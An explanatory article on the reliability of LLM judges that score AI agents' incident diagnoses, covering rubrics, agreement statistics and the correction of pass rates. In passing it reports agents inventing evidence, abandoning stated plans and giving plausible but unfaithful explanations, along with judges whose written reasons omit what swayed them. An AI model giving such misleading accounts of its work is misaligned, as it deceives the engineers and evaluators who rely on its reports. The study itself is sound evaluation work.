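# Using LLM judges to score the explanations of AI agents: reliability and rule-based alternatives

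## How an agent's explanation is scored

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling software tools and reading the results. Developers build such agents for root cause analysis, which means tracing a failure in a software or data system back to the fault that started it. The agent finishes with a diagnosis, made up of a stated cause and a free-text explanation. Many evaluations then use a second language model, the judge, to score the explanation.

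Researchers call the practice of using a large language model (LLM) to evaluate answers "LLM-as-a-judge". *Beyond Output Correctness* (2026), a study of how models reason about code, credits it to a 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues, which introduced MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chat assistants. A judge can pick the better of two answers or score a single answer directly, which is the usual method for a diagnosis.

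### From alert to diagnosis

A large online service consists of many small programs that call one another over a network. When one breaks, the programs that depend on it begin to fail too, so the first alert often comes from a program several steps away from the fault. The service records telemetry: logs of events, metrics such as memory use, and traces that follow one request from program to program.

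The agent usually starts from the alerts. In the common design, it writes down a thought, calls a tool, reads the result and reasons again. Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) tested this design on cloud failures in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*. Their tools let the agent inspect a component's alerts, list its neighbours in the system or find the paths between two components, and the agent had to give a reason with every call. The trajectory is the complete record of one such run. According to Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, it includes the agent's outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results.

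ITBench is an open-source benchmark of IT failures from IBM Research. In one of its incidents, someone changes a configuration file so that a load generator, a program that produces artificial user requests, sends more traffic. The requests overload the proxy at the front of the system, and its error rate and response time pass their alert thresholds. The alert points to the proxy even though the configuration file is the cause. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026) require agents on this benchmark to submit a structured file that lists each component involved, marks it as a cause or as only affected, and gives a written reason and a summary of evidence. The agent must also describe, link by link, how the fault spread, and explain every alert.

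### Why the named cause is not enough

Researchers who test agents often break the system themselves, so they know the true cause and could score an agent by whether it names that cause. But this would also give full marks to a correct guess, and an agent that always blames the component with the most prominent alert will sometimes be right. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026) calls such correct answers "keyword luck", and Kwok (2026), in *DataTrace*, argues that a correct cause deserves trust only when the agent inspected evidence that supports it. The same problem arises outside operations. In *Solver to System* (2026), agents had to decide whether scientific simulation code was valid, and the researchers added a judge because accuracy alone rewarded a correct verdict whatever the reason for it.

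An agent's diagnosis may lead engineers to roll back a release, throttle traffic or restart a service. *JustDiag!* (Bi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that before they act, they need to know what evidence the agent used, which alternatives it considered and which contradictions remain.

Jha and colleagues describe a flash sale in which traffic grows a little at each step along a chain of services until the database at the end runs out of memory. "The database ran out of memory" is true and sounds like a root cause, but restarting the database would not reduce the traffic. If the explanation had to state what changed and when, the engineer could notice that nothing in the database had changed.

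### Why free text leads to a judge

A program can match component names by rule, but explanations are harder to score because the same correct account can be worded in many ways. A common automatic measure is word-level F1, which combines the share of the agent's words that appear in a reference answer (precision) with the share of the reference's words that appear in the agent's answer (recall). If the reference is "memory leak in the checkout service", the wrong answer "memory leak in the payment service" shares five of its six words and gets an F1 of 0.83. The correct answer "checkout never frees allocated RAM" shares only one word and gets 0.18.

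Real data show a milder version of this. In *BenchTrace*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave two language models the records of agent runs in six kinds of task, including text adventure games and web shopping, and asked for one sentence on what had gone wrong in a given stretch. Word-level F1 was almost the same for both models, at 0.339 for Qwen3-32B and 0.330 for GPT-4.1, but a judge gave Qwen3-32B 0.597 and GPT-4.1 0.754. The models also had to pick the type of failure from a fixed list, which can be graded without a judge, and GPT-4.1 again scored higher, with 0.558 against 0.451. Word overlap therefore probably missed a real difference, although the list result does not show that the judge measured its size correctly. Riddell and colleagues object to similarity measures for a related reason, which is that a high score can mask a partly wrong diagnosis.

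Human experts can read for meaning, and Anthropic describes human grading as the gold standard, though slow and expensive. Studies can also produce many explanations to grade. Riddell and colleagues ran 48,000 simulated failure scenarios. Jha and colleagues ran 50 scenarios five times each, which gave them 250 diagnoses to grade for every model they tested. Even with a judge doing the grading, they restricted their detailed analysis to a few models because of the cost. In *Solver to System*, a human expert re-graded 20 explanations as a check on the judge, which is roughly as many as it is easy to have an expert read.

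### One judge call, step by step

The evaluator first writes a rubric, which sets out the criteria and the scale. For each case, a program fills a prompt template with the rubric, the diagnosis and any other material the judge should have, often a reference answer and sometimes the trajectory. The judge normally replies with a score and a short reason in a fixed format. The program parses each reply to extract the score, then averages the scores over all cases.

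The prompt that Huang and colleagues used is short enough to describe in full. It contains the true diagnosis, the model's predicted diagnosis and the numbers of the steps that both concern. The steps themselves are absent. The judge must decide whether the two texts describe the same underlying failure, on this scale:

- 2 if the prediction gives the same root cause and the same mistake by the agent, whatever the wording;
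- 1 if it finds the right general area but misses the specific cause or what the agent should have done;
- 0 if it describes a different failure, or is too vague to be informative.

Suppose the true diagnosis is that the agent kept pushing a locked door after the game had reported it locked, instead of fetching the key. "It ignored the message about the lock and never went for the key" would earn a 2, "It got stuck at the door" would earn a 1, and "It played inefficiently" would earn a 0. The judge replies in JSON, a plain-text format of labelled fields, with the score and one sentence of justification. The program halves each score to put it on a scale from 0 to 1, then takes the mean.

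The mean doesn't show how the individual scores are distributed. A mean of 0.75 could come from a model that is fully right three times out of four and wrong once, or from one that is fully right half the time and half right the rest.

Scoring against reference answers also carries over any errors in those answers. In BenchTrace, two AI models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the reference annotations, and a human expert resolved their disagreements about the most important failures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then served as the judge. Huang and colleagues report no comparison of this judge with human scores, so a high score means that a model that helped write the annotations judged the prediction to be similar to them.

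Evaluators differ in what they give the judge. Bi and colleagues used 66 real data-centre incidents, with no planted faults and sometimes no certain cause. The engineers responsible for the systems wrote the narratives that serve as reference answers. The researchers tell the judge in the prompt not to treat these narratives as infallible, so a diagnosis that differs from them can still earn partial credit if meaningful evidence supports it. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, documents graders that read a whole trajectory and score it on several dimensions, by default from 1 to 10, where higher is worse. Each stored grade can include the scores, a written explanation and the judge's own thinking.

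These choices limit what a score can measure. A judge that receives only a diagnosis and a reference answer can check whether they match, but not whether a log line the agent quotes exists.

### Several metrics in one pipeline

Large benchmarks run the judge as one step in a longer pipeline. The ITBench project publishes its pipeline as a toolkit called ITBench-Evaluations, which loads the true causes and the agents' output files, repairs malformed JSON where it can, sends each case to the judge, and reports averages with standard errors for each incident and overall. The toolkit has seven metrics for software incidents. Some concern the component the agent named, including how many links separate it from the true one. Others concern the reason given or the whole chain by which the fault spread. One gives partial credit when the agent missed the cause but correctly analyzed a downstream symptom.

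Jha and colleagues print the judge prompt for two of these metrics, which the judge computes in a single call. The judge first matches the agent's component names to those in the reference. Real names carry generated suffixes, and several objects can represent one service, so the reference lists aliases, and any alias of a true cause counts as correct. The judge then uses a calculator tool to compute precision, recall and F1 over the named causes. If an incident has two true causes and the agent names three components, including both causes, precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8.

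The second metric, root cause reasoning, covers only the causes the agent got right. For each one, the judge compares the agent's description of what went wrong with the reference description. An equivalent description scores 1, one with a missing or imprecise detail scores 0.5, and a wrong or absent one scores 0. For example, "Configmap updated" scores 0.5 if the reference description includes which feature flag someone set and in which configuration file. The metric is the average of these scores, or 0 if the agent found no true cause.

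Despite its name, the "reasoning" metric scores only the agent's description of the fault. The agent's file also has a field for evidence, but the scoring steps for this metric don't use it, and the judge receives no telemetry to check it against. An agent that guessed the feature flag would get the same mark as one that found the change in the records.

The same toolkit doesn't use a judge where the task allows it. For security compliance tasks, the agent writes a script and a policy, and four fixed yes-or-no checks test whether the files exist, the script collects valid data, the policy flags a violation, and the policy accepts a compliant system.

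### What a single score can mix

An explanation-quality score can reflect at least three properties of a diagnosis: whether the cause is right, whether the evidence supports it, and whether the text reads well. A diagnosis can have one of these properties without the others. For example, an agent may name the correct cause without giving any evidence, or present a wrong cause with real log lines and a coherent causal account.

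Many evaluations nevertheless add them up. Bi and colleagues had a judge rate each final diagnosis on four dimensions and combined the ratings as follows:

Outcome score = 0.40 × correctness + 0.25 × evidence grounding + 0.25 × causal coherence + 0.10 × actionability

On a scale of 0 to 100, a diagnosis with ratings of 100, 20, 60 and 50 gets a total of 65, and so does one with ratings of 40, 100, 80 and 40, though an engineer would treat the two very differently. The formula also allows a diagnosis with no credit for correctness to reach 60, which is more than the 57.7 that the best system in the study averaged. A judge would rarely rate a wrong diagnosis perfect on everything else, but a reader who sees only the total can't rule it out.

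One of their experiments suggests that such a total can change little when evidence is missing. When they switched off the part of their system that ties findings to telemetry, the share of findings with a link to evidence fell from 0.8 to zero, but the outcome score fell only from 53.6 to 49.1. A separate process score, for which the judge read a structured record of the investigation, fell from 53.8 to 35.4. The test covered only ten incidents, and outcome scores varied by more than 20 points from one incident to another, so the drop in the outcome score may be noise, though the larger drop in the process score is less likely to be.

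In another case, the system's explanation appeared well supported but was incorrect. The system attributed an incident to saturated disk writes and closed it as resolved, with no major conflicts on record and every claim for its preferred explanation assessed. In their narrative, the engineers attributed the incident to a burst of inbound traffic.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, and faithful if it reports what actually led the agent to its answer. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists the two as separate evaluations. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. For example, an agent might settle on a component because its name resembles the alert, then search for a log line that fits and present it as the reason. The log line may even be good evidence,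 but it isn't what led the agent to choose that component.

Jha and colleagues found that o4-mini and Claude Opus 4.5 each abandoned their stated investigation plans in more than half of cases. Some of these departures are harmless, since a good investigator changes plans when new facts arrive, but the researchers also saw agents forget steps or stop as soon as they had a minimal explanation. A judge can assess an explanation's plausibility from the final text alone, but it needs at least the trajectory to assess faithfulness. Even the trajectory may omit some of what influenced the model, because it records only what the model wrote and did.

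### Terms for assessing the judge

Validity is the degree to which a score measures what its users think it measures. Evaluators usually test it by comparing the judge's scores with experts' scores for the same diagnoses. Repeatability is the degree to which a judge gives the same score each time it receives the same input. A judge can be perfectly repeatable without being a valid measure of quality, for example if it passes everything.

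The false positive rate is the share of bad explanations, or of failed runs, that the judge passes. It can differ sharply between parts of a rubric. In *CLExEval* (2026), a study of medical reasoning, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, approved 15.5% of wrong diagnoses but 97.0% of incorrect chains of reasoning.

Raw agreement between a judge and an expert can look better than it is, because two raters who pass nearly everything will agree often by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement expected by chance,

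κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

so that 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. If a judge and an expert each pass 90 of 100 diagnoses, chance alone would make them agree on about 82. Should they agree on 90, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. BenchTrace offers a real example, though for a fixed rule rather than a judge: its automatic labels for whether an agent had avoided repeating a mistake were 81.8% accurate against reference labels, with a kappa of 0.538.

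## How accurately judge models score diagnoses

To measure a judge's accuracy, researchers need cases whose correct score they know. Some ask people to label an agent's real output. Others take a good explanation and damage it, so that a competent judge should score it lower. Accuracy figures from these studies range from zero to above 90%, and much of the spread comes from how the researchers set up the test.

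### Favourable results from failure diagnosis

Riddell and colleagues used GPT-5 to label reasoning failures in the trajectories of agents that had diagnosed cloud failures. The labels covered sixteen kinds of reasoning failure, such as inventing evidence or settling on one explanation too early. The agents ran on other models, because a judge may favour its own text. GPT-5 labelled 3,073 trajectories, about 100 for each combination of dataset, model and agent design.

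Two of the researchers then independently reviewed 30 of these trajectories, and the paper reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.92. As the paper words it, this figure could equally be agreement between GPT-5 and people or between the two reviewers. If it is agreement between the reviewers, it shows only that people can apply the sixteen definitions consistently.

Thirty cases are also too few to rule out a sizeable error rate. Even if GPT-5 had judged all thirty correctly, its true error rate could be as high as 9.5% (at 95% confidence), or about 290 of the 3,073 trajectories. The sample averages less than one trajectory for each of the study's 32 combinations of dataset, model and design, so it could not show whether GPT-5 did worse on one of them. It would also include few if any rare failures, such as arithmetic mistakes. The team had refined the definitions and the judge's prompt over seven rounds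 in which a person and a judge labelled the same outputs, so someone outside the team might agree with the judge less.

Some indirect evidence supports the labels. When GPT-5 marked an agent as fixed on one explanation or stuck repeating itself, the agent's diagnosis was at least 45% less likely to be right. The researchers determined correctness by comparing the diagnosis with the known fault, so this pattern does not depend on GPT-5's opinion of the answer. It suggests that the labels are informative on average, though any single label may be wrong.

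*SLS-BENCH* (Iakovlev, Spanring and Flechl, 2026) tested its judges in more detail. The agents read a synthetic log file of about 56,000 lines and write an incident summary with a root cause, a chain of events and supporting evidence. The judge, which doesn't see the logs, compares this summary with a reference summary and picks one of five labels, from "mismatch" to "strong match".

To choose a judge, the team built a calibration set of 50 summaries, with one at each of five grades for each of ten incidents. A language model paraphrased the reference summary to make the strong match, then degraded the paraphrase step by step to make the next three grades. For the mismatch, the team paired the problem with an answer from a different incident. GPT-5.2 gave the intended label to 45 of the 50 summaries (90%). With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%, and it would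 be wider if it accounted for the summaries coming from only ten incidents. The team also chose GPT-5.2 because of this result, and choosing a judge by its score tends to make that score slightly too high.

Larger runs then showed that GPT-5.2 was biased towards strictness, sometimes taking marks off for harmless additions such as extra values from the logs. Revising the rubric didn't stop this, so the team added Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a second judge and averaged the two scores. Sonnet was more lenient towards additions, but it missed more real violations of the rubric and got only 62% of the labels right on the calibration set.

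Despite this gap, the two judges ranked the 14 tested models in almost the same order, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.98 (1 means identical orderings). Averaging over 90 incidents cancels many individual mistakes, and the models' final scores were far apart, ranging from 0.06 to 0.73. A judge can therefore rank models well even if it is wrong about more than a third of individual summaries.

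A small human check showed the same difference between ranking and scoring. One evaluator graded 25 summaries from five models against the actual logs, without knowing which model wrote each one. The human and the judges ranked the models identically, but the best model averaged 0.95 from the human and 0.63 from the judges. Iakovlev and colleagues treat 0.75 as the threshold for a reliable reconstruction, so this model would pass only on the human's scores. The human's shorter, more lenient rubric probably explains some of the gap in scores.

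The judges responded more to meaning than to wording. When a model reworded all 90 reference summaries but kept their content, the judges gave them an average score of 0.99. When the model changed the content but kept most of the words, the average fell to 0.17.

### Small errors in long texts

An agent's explanation can be mostly sound but contain one invented piece of evidence. *Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges notice single errors like this in the work of deep research agents, which search for information over many steps and write a long report with citations. A language model inserted one error into a trajectory or report and left the rest unchanged. For example, it might credit a claim to a source that doesn't support it or drop one of the user's conditions from a search. Two annotators verified every pair of original and altered versions, with a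 kappa of 0.86 between them, and the final set had 472 pairs.

Each judge scored the original and the damaged version separately, and was correct only if it gave the original a strictly higher score. Across 14 judge models, the highest accuracy was 45.7% for errors in reasoning, 54.5% for errors in tool use and 47.5% for errors in the final report. Qwen3-32B got none of the 140 reasoning pairs right.

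Ties count as errors, so accuracy below 50% doesn't necessarily mean that the judges did worse than chance. When a judge scored a whole trajectory, it rated four qualities from 1 to 5 and a program averaged the ratings. The average could only change in steps of a quarter point, so a judge might detect one bad step among many and still give both versions the same score. The accuracy figure does not distinguish these ties from cases where the judge scored the damaged version higher. Either outcome is a problem for scoring explanations, because an agent could fabricate a citation without losing points.

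Errors about evidence were among the hardest to catch. GPT-5.4 detected only 37.0% of the 54 cases in which an agent cited the wrong source or stated something that no source contained, but it detected 10 of the 11 cases in which an agent chose the wrong tool.

Judges were more accurate when they scored one step or passage at a time. On reasoning errors, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 37.1% to 55.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 24.1% to 55.4%. But some problems, such as a report drifting off topic, are easier to see in the whole text. Accuracy fell when the judge had to pick the original from a group that also included four to seven damaged versions. Developers give judges a similar task when they have them choose the best of several attempts.

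Diagnoses also contain claims about numbers, for example that memory use doubled at a certain time. For *TSQueryBench*, Sivalingam, Mandal and colleagues (2026) generated 500 series of numbers and used rules to write a correct, a partly correct and an incorrect explanation of each. In one series, the value jumps from 16.17 to 89.20 at step 35, a rise of about 452%. The correct explanation gives the right step and size, the partly correct one gives the right step but a rise of 470%, and the incorrect one reports no significant anomaly and places the largest deviation near step 40. The judge received the raw series and one explanation, without a reference answer, and had to choose one of the three grades.

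Random guessing would be right a third of the time. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29% and Claude 3 Haiku 35%, so neither did meaningfully better than chance. Qwen 3 8B did best with 72%, followed by Gemma 4 31B with 67%, but Qwen's accuracy ranged from 96% on isolated spikes to 45% on questions about which of several spikes was largest. Most of the models tested are small or old, and stronger ones may do much better.

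The best model had an error rate of 28% as a judge, and an evaluator needs that figure to decide whether to trust it. Sivalingam and colleagues read their results as support for LLM judges because every model was better at scoring explanations than at writing correct ones. When the models wrote their own explanations, only 13% to 38% were fully correct. This comparison makes scoring look easier than it is, because guessing among three grades is right a third of the time, but guessing almost never produces a correct free-text explanation with exact numbers.

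### What a reference answer adds

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro as a judge on 720 plans that people had already labelled. Its judgments matched the human labels on 92.22% of the plans when it had a reference solution and on 80.83% of the same plans when it didn't.

The drop of 11 points hides a larger change in the errors that matter most. The published precision and recall are enough to work out how many plans fall in each group, if "positive" means a correct plan:

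| | With reference | Without reference |
|---|---|---|
| Correct plans that the judge passed, of 413 | 401 (97.1%) | 371 (89.8%) |
| Incorrect plans that the judge passed, of 307 | 44 (14.3%) | 96 (31.3%) |

Without the reference, the judge's false positive rate more than doubled. In root cause analysis, evaluators have a reference answer when they plant the fault themselves, but engineers in a live incident do not. If the pattern carries over to diagnoses, a judge that looked reliable in the test system would pass far more bad explanations in production.

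A judge given a reference answer may reject a valid answer merely because it differs from the reference. *Agent Planning Benchmark* uses a rubric that doesn't count a different path as an error in itself. On 54 plans that were correct but different from the reference, its judge agreed with people 92.6% of the time.

References don't help every judge, however. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tests judges on tasks where an agent must call several software tools in a workable order, because some calls need the results of others. A program scores properties such as the choice and order of tools, and the benchmark measures how often each judge agrees with it. When six judges also received the correct answer, agreement fell by 1.5 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and by 3.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *AgentJudgeBench* suggests that these two models followed the supplied answer too rigidly.

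Across the judges overall, agreement fell as the tasks got harder, and it fell 1.5 times faster when the judges did not have the correct answer. On the hardest tasks without the answer, agreement was between 77% and 82% for all six judges, which ranged from a 20-billion-parameter model to the largest commercial ones. At least among these six, using a larger judge did not make up for the missing answer.

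### Rubrics, written reasoning and temperature

Developers can also try to improve a judge by changing its prompt or settings. *AgentJudgeBench* compared three common changes. A structured rubric raised agreement by up to 6.5 points, although the gain varied with the judge and the model that produced the answers. Asking the judge to reason step by step before scoring had a negligible effect, as did changing its temperature, which controls how random its output is.

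The temperature result is unsurprising, since a lower temperature makes a judge more repeatable but not more valid.

Wang and colleagues found larger effects from rubrics, in both directions. When Gemini 3.1 Pro scored reports passage by passage, a rubric raised its accuracy from 23.2% to 56.9%. When Qwen3-32B scored trajectories step by step, a rubric lowered its accuracy from 34.3% to 21.4%. Wang and colleagues think a weaker model struggles to read a long trajectory and score several qualities at once, so the rubric's extra structure becomes noise. Step-by-step reasoning helped mainly when strong judges applied a rubric to finished reports.

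These results support rubrics for finished explanations more than for trajectories. An evaluator should also test a new prompt on labelled cases before adopting it, because a rubric that helps one judge can make another less accurate.

### Why the figures differ

The table shows how much the tests differ in what they asked of the judge.

| Study | What the judge scored | Where the known answer came from | Result |
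|---|---|---|---|
| Iakovlev and colleagues | Incident summaries, with a reference | An LLM wrote one summary for each of five grades | 90% and 62% for two judges |
| Wang and colleagues | Research trajectories and reports | An LLM planted one error in each pair | 45.7% to 54.5% for the best judges on whole texts |
| Sivalingam and colleagues | Explanations of number series | Fixed rules wrote all three grades | 29% to 72% |
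| *Agent Planning Benchmark* | Agent plans | People labelled the plans | 92.2% with a reference, 80.8% without |
| *AgentJudgeBench* | Sequences of tool calls | A program computed the scores | 77% to 82% on hard tasks without a reference |

How researchers make the bad examples strongly affects how accurate a judge appears. In the calibration set for *SLS-BENCH*, the weaker summaries broke thresholds stated in the judge's rubric, and the worst ones described a different incident. The edits in *Time to REFLECT* changed one spot in a long text and kept it fluent.

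Language models can sometimes catch small errors, however. While building their benchmark, Iakovlev and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to verify its components, and they planted violations by hand in 50 accepted examples of each type. The verifier caught 98% of the violations. Its task was to check a document against a list of requirements and report anything that failed, which is narrower than giving an overall grade. It also raised some false alarms. When the team ran many checks in a row, late failures often came from an overly rigid reading of the requirements.

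The number of possible labels also affects agreement. In *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026), LLMs judged why phone-operating agents had failed. With six possible causes, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the human label 45.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.277. With the causes merged into two groups, agreement rose to 75.3%, but kappa rose only to 0.353. Both kappas are far below the 0.92 that GPT-5 reached on a similar task in Riddell and colleagues' study. That figure also warrants caution because it comes from only 30 trajectories, compared with 559 labels for the phone agents.

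Raw agreement is especially misleading when most responses fail. *TraceDance* (2026) builds tests from records of real agent use, and its panel of three judges agreed with human pass-or-fail ratings 81.0% of the time. The human raters passed only 16.7% of responses, so a judge that failed every response would have agreed with them 83.3% of the time. The panel's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.40, so it did somewhat better than chance.

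A judge that scores every explanation 20 points higher than humans do still correlates perfectly with them, so a high correlation doesn't show that its scores are accurate. *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* (2026), a benchmark of planning in the physical world, reports a rank correlation of 0.835 between GPT-5.6-sol and the average of three human ratings, but the model's scores were too high. It sometimes gave too much credit to answers that named the relevant actions but left out the change that makes a later step possible. A diagnosis can similarly list the right events without explaining how one caused the next.

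Human labels are also an imperfect standard. The two annotators in *TraceDance* had a kappa of only 0.31, and in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two people who judged whether an agent had followed a written policy had a kappa of 0.306. A judge can't agree closely with both people when they disagree with each other. In *AgentJudgeBench*, the best judge depended on the standard used. QwQ-32B matched the program best when it had the correct answer, while GPT-OSS-120B matched human reviewers best.

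### Whether a judge separates the criteria

Many rubrics score the cause, the mechanism and the evidence separately. Separate scores are useful only if the judge assesses each criterion on its own. A judge might instead base every score on one overall assessment, so that a well-written account of the mechanism also raises the score for evidence.

Different average scores for two criteria are only weak evidence that a judge assesses them separately. In *SLS-BENCH*, the strongest models scored close to the maximum for the overall diagnosis but only about 0.7 to 0.8 for how well log evidence supported their claims. The researchers examined one strong model's summaries with the lowest support scores and found that it had mostly omitted or misread key evidence, so the support score seems to reflect something real. But a judge could also produce different averages by scoring evidence more strictly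 in every case, without checking it any more closely.

Comparing the scores case by case would be more informative. If the evidence and mechanism scores almost always rise and fall together, reporting both adds little. Even then, the cause of the correlation is unclear, because good agents may be good at both.

An evaluator can resolve this by changing one thing at a time, such as replacing a valid log reference with an irrelevant one and leaving the rest of the explanation unchanged. If the judge separates the criteria, the evidence score should fall while the mechanism score stays roughly the same. *Time to REFLECT* uses pairs of this form, but its main accuracy measure uses the average of all rubric scores, so a fall in the wrong score can count as a success.

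### How judge errors change a pass rate

Evaluators often turn scores into a pass rate, the share of explanations that the judge accepts. Let p be the true share of good explanations. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of good explanations that the judge passes, and let FPR be the false positive rate. Then

observed pass rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

Suppose 40% of an agent's explanations are good, and the judge passes 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. These pass rates are close to those of Gemini 3 Pro without a reference. The judge would pass 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 54% of all explanations, which is 14 percentage points above the true share of good ones.

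If a second agent is equally good but writes more persuasively, so that half of its bad explanations pass, its observed rate is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66. It would lead the first agent by 12 points on a leaderboard only because its writing is more persuasive.

Judge errors also shrink the measured differences between agents. With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, an agent with 10% good explanations scores 36%, and one with 90% scores 84%, so a true gap of 80 points shrinks to 48. Weak agents gain the most because they have more bad explanations that the judge can pass by mistake.

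A judge's pass rate can be roughly correct even when many of its individual verdicts are wrong, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. In the planning study, 57.4% of the plans were correct, and the judge without a reference passed 64.9%. Its pass rate was only 7.5 points too high, although it misjudged 138 of the 720 plans.

### Estimating the true pass rate

If the evaluator knows the judge's error rates, they can solve the formula for p:

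p = (observed pass rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the first agent, this gives (0.54 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.4, the correct value. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

The correction needs error rates that fit the agent being scored. If the evaluator measured the FPR on the first agent and applied it to the second, the second agent's corrected score would be (0.66 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 0.6. The two agents are equally good, but their corrected scores would be 20 points apart, compared with 12 before correction. The human-labelled cases should therefore come from each agent being compared.

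The evaluator also needs many human labels. Suppose they estimate the FPR of 0.3 from 30 bad explanations. That estimate has a standard error of about 0.08, and in this example an error in the FPR shifts p by the same amount. The sampling error from 500 judged diagnoses adds only about 0.04. Judging thousands more diagnoses would barely help, because most of the uncertainty comes from having so few human labels.

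When TPR and FPR are close together, the formula divides by a number near zero, which greatly magnifies small errors. When they are equal, the formula is undefined because the judge passes good and bad explanations at the same rate.

The *CLExEval* judge is an extreme example from medical diagnosis. It passed 97% of incorrect reasoning. If it also passed all correct reasoning, a system whose reasoning was always wrong would score 97%, and one whose reasoning was always right would score 100%. A one-point change in the observed rate would then move the estimate of p, the true share of correct reasoning, by 33 points, so no realistic number of cases could make the reasoning score precise enough to use. The judge was much stricter with wrong final diagnoses, so its scores for final diagnoses could still be worth correcting.

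The formula can also give impossible results. If the observed pass rate is 0.25, the estimated FPR is 0.3 and the TPR is 0.9, p is about −0.08. This can happen by chance alone, because the observed pass rate and the FPR are both estimates.

Constrained estimation avoids this. The evaluator finds the values of p, TPR and FPR between 0 and 1 that make the data most likely, and can also require the TPR to be at least as high as the FPR. This method gives the same answer as the simple formula when that answer is possible, and otherwise adjusts the error rates as well. For example, if the judge passed 9 of 30 bad explanations in the labelled set and 125 of 500 new explanations, the best fit is p = 0 with an FPR of 134/530, or about 0.25, instead of a negative share of good explanations.

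An evaluator may know only a plausible range for an error rate. With an observed rate of 0.54, a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR between 0.2 and 0.4, p lies between 0.28 and 0.49. Reporting that range is more honest than picking the middle value, and it lets readers see whether two agents really differ.

### Uncertainty about a single diagnosis

A corrected pass rate describes a group of diagnoses, but an engineer with one diagnosis that a judge scored 4 out of 5 needs to know how far off that score might be. Conformal prediction, a general statistical method, replaces the single score with a set of plausible scores.

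For each diagnosis that people have graded, the evaluator records how far the judge's score was from the human grade. With 99 diagnoses and a target of 90%, they sort these differences and take the 90th smallest. (With n diagnoses, it is the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.) If that difference is 1, a judge's score of 4 becomes the set {3, 4, 5}. If it is 2, the set is {2, 3, 4, 5}, which excludes only the lowest grade.

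This version gives nearly every diagnosis a set of the same width. If the judge model provides a probability for each grade, the evaluator can use those probabilities instead. For each labelled case, they record how far the judge's probability for the human's grade fell below 1, and they use these values to set a minimum probability in the same way. The set for a new diagnosis contains every grade whose probability is above that minimum. Clear cases can get one grade and doubtful ones several, so a team might send diagnoses with wide sets to a human reviewer.

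With a 90% target, the set will contain the human grade at least 90% of the time on average, however poor the judge is, though a poor judge produces wider sets. This guarantee holds only if new diagnoses resemble the labelled ones, so it may fail when developers change the agent. Even when the set contains the human grade, that grade can be wrong.

The 90% target is an average across all explanations, so if 10% of them are bad, the sets can meet it even when they miss the human grade for every bad one. Evaluators can prevent this by calculating a separate cutoff for each human grade. With a 90% target, this requires at least nine labelled cases per grade, and many more for a stable cutoff, so someone has to find and label enough bad explanations first.

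## Why a judge's written reasons do not verify its score

A developer whose agent got 2 out of 5 for a diagnosis can learn why from the judge's printed reason only if that reason matches what actually produced the score.

### What makes a judge opaque

Anyone can check a word-level F1 score by counting the words and applying the formula. An LLM judge's score can't be checked this way, because the rubric is only part of the input to a neural network with billions of weights. The network is not guaranteed to apply the rubric as written, and nobody can identify the step that deducted a point for missing evidence.

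The weights may also be closed. An evaluator who uses a hosted model sends text to a company's servers and gets text back. They can't examine the network, keep a copy of it or confirm that the company hasn't changed it.

A judge's written reason does not verify its score, because the same network generates both in the same way. No mechanism compares the reason with the computation that led to the score.

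Open weights let an evaluator download the judge model, keep an exact copy and rerun it years later. But the network still contains no readable scoring rule, and the reasons it gives for a score are still generated text.

### The case for printed reasons

A score of 2 with no reason gives a developer nothing specific to dispute. If the judge adds "the diagnosis never names the feature flag", the developer can check that claim in a minute, and a person can overturn the score if the diagnosis does name the flag. Some evidence suggests that giving reasons also improves the scores. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which judges agreed better with people when the judges wrote out their reasoning.

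This is a good argument for reading the reasons, but the developer's check only establishes whether a statement about the diagnosis is true. Even if the flag is missing, the judge may have given a low score because the text was short.

A language model generates text from left to right, so a reason written after the score can't have influenced it. A reason written before the score can influence it, but so can everything in the prompt.

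### Changing a label and leaving the text alone

Researchers can test whether a judge's reasons are faithful by changing an irrelevant detail in the prompt. If the verdict changes, the detail influenced it, and faithful reasons should mention that detail.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, ran this test on five open-weight judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each judge compared pairs of summaries and explained its choice. In the main test, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so they differed little in quality. The researchers showed the pairs without labels, then with labels attributing one summary to a language model and the other to an older summarising program. They also swapped the labels and tried badges that looked credible but carried no information.

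Without labels, the judges split fairly evenly. Gemma-2-9B chose the first summary 540 times out of 1,000. When the first summary carried the language-model label, Gemma and two other judges chose it all 1,000 times. When the labels were swapped, the judges still chose the first summary at least 750 times, though their preference should have reversed if they had simply favoured the language-model label. The labels clearly affected the verdicts, but it isn't clear how.

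In another condition, the judges first gave verdicts with the wrong labels and then received the right ones. They changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases, although the summaries were the same. The text alone can't have determined the first verdict, whatever reasons the judges gave for it.

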